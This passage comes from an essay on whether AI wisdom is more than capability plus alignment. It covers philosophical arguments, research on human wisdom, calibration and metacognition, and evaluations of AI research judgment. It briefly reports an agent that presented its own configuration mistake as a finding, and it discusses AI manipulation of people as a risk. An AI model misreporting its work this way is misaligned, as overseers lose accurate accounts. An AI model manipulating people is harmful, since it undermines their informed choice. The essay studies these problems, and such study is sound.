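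This gives Herd much of what he asked for, because wisdom is no longer much of a rival to alignment if it is a way to achieve alignment's goals. The paper's remaining objections are that people disagree about values and that today's values may be mistaken. These do not count against the formula "intelligence plus correct values", since correct values are by definition not mistaken, but they do show how far anyone is from being able to build what the formula describes.

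### Questions that nobody can check

If a very capable system with good goals could still lack something, the gap would most likely appear in questions that no test settles. Anthony DiGiovanni illustrates this with a dialogue between two copies of an imaginary AI called AlignedBot. AlignedBot is as capable as possible in every field with objective feedback, and it has already secured the world against extinction.

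The copies are discussing acausal trade, the idea that agents who can never communicate might still cooperate if each can reason about how the other decides. One asks how likely distant superintelligences are to make decisions in a similar way to the copies. The other answers 0.213 and gives an impressive argument. Asked why it trusts the principles behind the argument, it says that they work, because they produced accurate forecasts in many other settings. The first copy objects that those principles are the standards for deciding what counts as "working". They consider asking more copies to reflect on this, but they are already doing that. Finally they decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and idealize those views, but they don't know what "idealize" means.

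DiGiovanni uses the term "wisdom concepts" for ideas that help define what would count as a catastrophic mistake, but on which nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. Examples include what makes a belief rational, which decision theory to follow, and how to allow for possibilities one has never thought of. An early error about these could be permanent. For example, an AI might commit itself to doing whatever a "maximally wise" version of its present self would have wanted, and define "maximally wise" by its current way of assigning probabilities. If it later decided that this whole approach to uncertainty was wrong, the commitment would still bind it.

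A standard model of choice shows why ability and goals might not be enough. An agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability of each state and U(a, s) is how good the result would be. Alignment is about U. Capability is about how well the agent works out the sum and learns from evidence. But P has to start somewhere. Evidence usually pulls different starting points together, so the choice matters less as an agent learns more. With acausal trade, there may be no evidence to do this.

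Two agents could have the same goals and ability but disagree about how likely distant agents are to reason as they do. Each can make a sacrifice of 1 unit that brings 3 units of benefit if the distant agents reason as it does, and none otherwise. The first agent puts the chance of this at 0.2, so it expects 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4 and declines. The second puts it at 0.6, so it expects 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 and makes the sacrifice. If they can never observe the distant agents, they won't find out who was right.

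The two agents clearly differ in something besides their goals and their skill at reaching them. Whether this difference is a third ingredient of wisdom depends on what would make one starting point better. If there is a fact about which probability is more reasonable, the agent that misses it lacks an ability, even though nobody can test for that ability. If the better starting point is whichever one people would endorse after reflection, giving it to the agent is a matter of alignment. DiGiovanni suspects that such attitudes do not reduce to preferences in the usual sense, but considers this controversial and not central to the argument. If there is also no fact about which of these attitudes is more reasonable, it is hard to see why either agent would be wiser.

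So the dialogue probably reveals a hard part of capability and alignment rather than a third ingredient. It does refute a narrower claim that skeptics may be tempted to make, that wisdom is just measurable ability plus good intentions. To keep reducing wisdom to capability plus alignment, a skeptic has to either count abilities that nobody can test or extend alignment to cover a system's reasoning as well as its goals. DiGiovanni allows that successful intent alignment might include the right attitudes by definition, but nobody could infer that an AI had those attitudes just from seeing that it had not seized power.

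### Whether good philosophy comes by default

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), takes the second of these routes. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He splits the problem into capability (being good at the sort of philosophy people would endorse on reflection) and disposition (actually doing that sort of philosophy). He expects capability to arrive by default eventually, because a superintelligent system would know how people extend their ideas to new cases. Disposition is his main worry, because the system might not care about extending them the same way.

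Carlsmith's most urgent example is manipulation. An AI that predicts people very well may know that they will agree to a plan if it is described one way and refuse if it is described another way. Asking them which description is fair may not help, because the wording of that question could also decide the answer. The AI needs its own view of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and people have only a rough one to teach it. Carlsmith thinks many philosophical mistakes are harmless, such as being wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and that it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. But systematic manipulation could be catastrophic, and the problem would come up early, while people were still relying on such systems for alignment research.

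On this account, the apparent third ingredient is an especially difficult part of alignment. It is difficult partly because ethical judgments never get the feedback that forecasts eventually get. But alignment now applies to a way of reasoning, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues mean by aligning AI with the right strategies. A skeptic who follows Carlsmith keeps the formula of capability plus alignment but accepts much of the advocates' research program. Carlsmith suggests, for instance, collecting examples of skilled people extending a principle to a new case, and studying what AI systems do when they reflect on their own ethical views.

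"Eventually" may also be too late. In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, a reader asks what happens if AI systems overtake people in most fields but lag behind in philosophy. By then, it may no longer be possible to stop. Carlsmith says the timing could matter a lot. Herd is more hopeful about advisers, since companies have commercial reasons to train them for good judgment anyway. But Herd warns that an adviser that flatters people and only sounds wise would do harm.

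In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is less confident that AI will become good at philosophy by default. Evolution never selected people for correct views on philosophical puzzles, but it gave them a general ability to reason that turned out to help, and training for general intelligence might do the same for AI. But reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and a system that starts from the wrong moral intuitions could become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog finds both outcomes plausible, and gives about 60% odds that people could even in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

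If those answers exist and better reasoning leads to them, the missing piece is a capability. If the answers depend on starting intuitions, someone has to choose those intuitions, which looks more like alignment. Bentham's Bulldog's favorite plan, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, is meant to avoid that choice. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason by different principles, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system on the other questions. AlignedBot gave the same answer when it said its principles worked. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the plan may fail, because the right way to reason about checkable questions may not be right for the rest.

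## Evidence from tests: does good judgment come apart from ability?

The questions that divide DiGiovanni's two AlignedBots have no answer key, but we can eventually check much of ordinary judgment against what happens, such as when a forecast fails or an experiment wastes a week. If good judgment can vary independently of ability, some people and some AI models should do equally well on ordinary tests but differ in how well they judge.

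### Wisdom and intelligence in people

Psychologists have looked for a gap between good judgment and ability in people for decades. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) pools earlier studies of how wisdom scores relate to intelligence, age, personality and well-being. It separates performance tests, which raters score, from self-report questionnaires. One standard performance-test problem concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. On one questionnaire, people rate whether they are harder to upset than they used to be.

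Scores on both kinds of test correlated with openness to experience and with well-being. Dong and colleagues do not list intelligence among the traits that correlated with both. The link between wisdom and intelligence presumably depends on the test. The marriage problem comes from a test that gives credit for rich factual knowledge about life, which intelligent people probably acquire faster, whereas reporting peace of mind doesn't require a high IQ. *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of popular measures, notes that each measure represents a particular theory of wisdom and that the theories differ a lot. So no single coefficient can express how closely wisdom and intelligence are related.

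In *A route to well-being* (2013), Grossmann and colleagues tested a random sample of Americans (241 people, according to the blog summary *Wisdom is associated with well-being* (2016)) on intelligence and on how they reasoned about social conflicts. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. Intelligence was not associated with well-being. The link between wise reasoning and well-being remained after the researchers controlled for verbal ability, personality and socioeconomic factors.

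This is better evidence than a low correlation between the two tests would be. If wise-reasoning scores were only a noisy measure of intelligence, they could not predict well-being when intelligence doesn't. They must reflect something else, though it may not be wisdom. People in happy relationships may find it easier to see the other side of a quarrel.

A low correlation can mislead because unreliable tests make any relationship look weaker. If the true correlation between two traits is ρ, and the tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

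ρ × √(r₁ × r₂).

Suppose the true correlation between wisdom and intelligence is 0.5 and the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. For the wisdom test, take 0.48, the correlation between two sittings of the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale two years apart. The expected result is 0.5 × √(0.48 × 0.9), or about 0.33. A researcher would then underestimate the relationship by a third. (The true loss would be smaller if some people really did become wiser or more foolish in those two years.)

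Even a truly weak correlation between wisdom and intelligence would be little evidence against reduction by default, the forecast that models will gain wisdom as they improve. Height and reading ability are nearly unrelated among adults, but children read better as they get taller because they grow and go to school over the same years. Similarly, wisdom and intelligence could be nearly unrelated among adults and still rise together from one generation of AI models to the next.

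### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Tests on language models can separate judgment from ability more clearly, because researchers can compare models that are equally accurate. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first model's stated confidence is 95% when it is right and 55% when it is wrong. The second model's stated confidence is 90% every time.

The Brier score measures how far these confidence levels are from the truth. For each answer, one takes the gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and then averages over all the answers. Lower is better. The two models score

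0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.55² = 0.0625

0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 0.17.

The difference matters if the models are allowed to decline to answer. If both must abstain when their confidence is below 60%, the first model withholds only its 20 wrong answers, while the second answers every question and gets 20 wrong.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
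| Brier score | 0.0625 | 0.17 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 15 points | 10 points |
| Errors if it abstains below 60% | 0 | 20 |

The third row may be surprising because the first model has worse calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Its answers at 95% are always right and its answers at 55% are always wrong, so its confidence is 5 points too low in the first case and 55 points too high in the second. The second model is 10 points too confident throughout. Saying 80% every time would make it perfectly calibrated and lower its Brier score to 0.16, but its confidence would still give no indication of which answers to withhold. The first model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a skill usually called discrimination. An agent that is about to delete a database needs discrimination more than it needs accurate average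 confidence.

Discrimination is harder to measure fairly when models differ in accuracy, because someone who knows a subject well also finds it easier to notice mistakes. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory. They first measure d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart, such as true and false statements, regardless of any general tendency to answer "true". They then measure how well the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calculate the d′ that would produce that separation in someone who monitored their own answers perfectly. This second value is called meta-d′.

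Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. If a model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, its efficiency is 0.5, so its confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers. The second model in the example has an efficiency of zero because its confidence never changes.

This ratio would be a good test of reduction by default. If it rose from one generation of models to the next, general progress would be improving self-monitoring as well as knowledge. If it stayed flat, newer models would still catch more of their own mistakes, but only because they knew more.

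### Choosing experiments

Johnson and colleagues think current models are weak at this kind of self-monitoring. They grant that models have some rudimentary metacognition, such as the ability to judge whether a step went in the right direction on easier mathematics problems. But they write that models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and that models have a poor grasp of their own capabilities and the strength of their evidence.

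Research is a good test of the last of these, because researchers constantly have to decide whether a result means anything. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from them. They built eight open-ended AI research problems, such as curating training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgment from programming skill, they split the work between two agents. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, wrote and ran all the code. Each run could use 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

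The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the computing time that expert needed divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same quality. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the model scores 2.

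The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between problems. Since December 2025 the leading models' score has doubled about every three months, whereas before that it doubled every 14 months. The quality of their final results, ignoring the time taken, has improved more slowly and has not sped up in the same way.

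These gains closely follow general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and since December 2025 the TasteVal score has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in that index. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement may be a byproduct of general progress, since AI companies may not yet be training directly for this kind of judgment. This is about the best evidence there is for reduction by default, because a skill that most people would call judgment, measured apart from coding, seems to have improved quickly without anyone trying to improve it.

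This is a narrow kind of judgment, though. The models were given the problems, so they didn't have to decide what was worth studying, and in most runs they could check their progress against a fast and reliable score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Both models then built their own tests. Opus 5.0, the newer model, often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the hidden score badly.

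Models also did worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, which fits the complaint that models misjudge the strength of their evidence. Yet Fable 5.1 was roughly as efficient overall as the experts, so a model can apparently match good researchers without this basic check. The check may also have mattered less here than usual, because the problems were designed to have little scoring noise.

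Two further experiments in *TasteVal* come closer to testing metacognition. In one, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. Simply repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608 on the researchers' scale, and random variation alone accounted for at least 0.211. Newer models have closed about half the gap between these two figures. But the models gave each prediction as a single number without a confidence estimate, so the experiment mostly measured their knowledge of machine learning.

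In the other experiment, the researchers made Opus 5.0 think for longer while its experiments ran. It then often started writing down numerical predictions before the results came in and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early, which are habits a good supervisor tries to teach. With the extra thinking, it was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the habits may not have helped at all.

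### Choosing questions and judging one's own work

Models do worse when they have to decide what to study. Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI research proposals with published work by a leading political scientist in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic reported a similar result in August 2026. On a benchmark built from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers, Claude Fable 5 agreed with them about research proposals 60% of the time, while people agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

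The widest shortfall comes from management research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, had eleven leading models sort research pitches into four levels of quality. The models averaged 31% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models that the researchers then trained on journals' publication decisions did much better. The models without this training date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones might do better. Still, models that were good at many other things had not picked up this skill, and producing it took targeted training. It is less clear what that training taught, because journal editors have fashions and blind spots, and a model that learns to predict their decisions learns those too.

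Epoch AI has tested judgment on more varied work by giving models tasks from its own office, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Its staff scored the output against the requirements they would set for a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment.

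In one failure from that round, as in the PocketOS deletion, the agent didn't check one of its own assumptions. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Johnson and colleagues would call this a failure of outcome monitoring, since asking why so many runs had returned no answer would probably have revealed the mistake.

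*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported a second round of testing with newer versions. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on models to review their own work.

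The 17-point gap is at least as likely to have another explanation as to show that two equally able models differ in judgment. An index is an average, so two models can reach the same score with different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on the index, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering. If the newer pair differ in the same way, some of the gap may reflect skill with code and tools rather than judgment.

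The first round, in October, also weakens the case. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on the index and tied on the office tasks, whereas the pair that nearly tied on the index in November did very unequal work. Two pairs of models and one employer's tasks are too few to show which result is typical. The average also reflects much besides judgment. A model loses points for both a cluttered chart and a misread experiment, but only the misread experiment is clearly a failure to monitor its own thinking.

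Johnson and colleagues are therefore partly right about current models. Models released after they wrote showed the weakness they describe, a poor sense of how much the evidence supports, in both *TasteVal* and Epoch's office. But the models failed on tasks where someone can say what the right answer was. Johnson and colleagues define wisdom as requiring perspectival metacognition, which involves weighing conflicting points of view, and none of these tests was designed to measure that.

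### Whether a separate skill is still a capability

A skeptic can accept all of these results. People can be good at vocabulary and bad at spatial reasoning, yet both are abilities. Knowing which of one's answers to distrust is also a capability, because it helps with nearly any goal. A burglar who knows which alarms he can't disable gets caught less often than an equally skilled one who thinks he can disable them all. So even conclusive evidence that metacognitive efficiency varies independently of accuracy would not refute reduction by definition, because it would show only that capability has more than one part, which nobody disputes.

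The reply works, but it makes the skeptic's forecast harder to defend. If capability is a bundle of separable skills, "models are getting more capable" no longer implies that every skill is improving, so the skeptic has to defend reduction by default one skill at a time. The forecast looks good for choosing experiments but worse, so far, for choosing research questions. Training may explain the difference, because a company can run an experiment, score it within minutes and reward the model, while the value of a research question may take years to become clear. Carlsmith expects even philosophical capability to arrive by default eventually, and these tests cover too short a period to prove him wrong.
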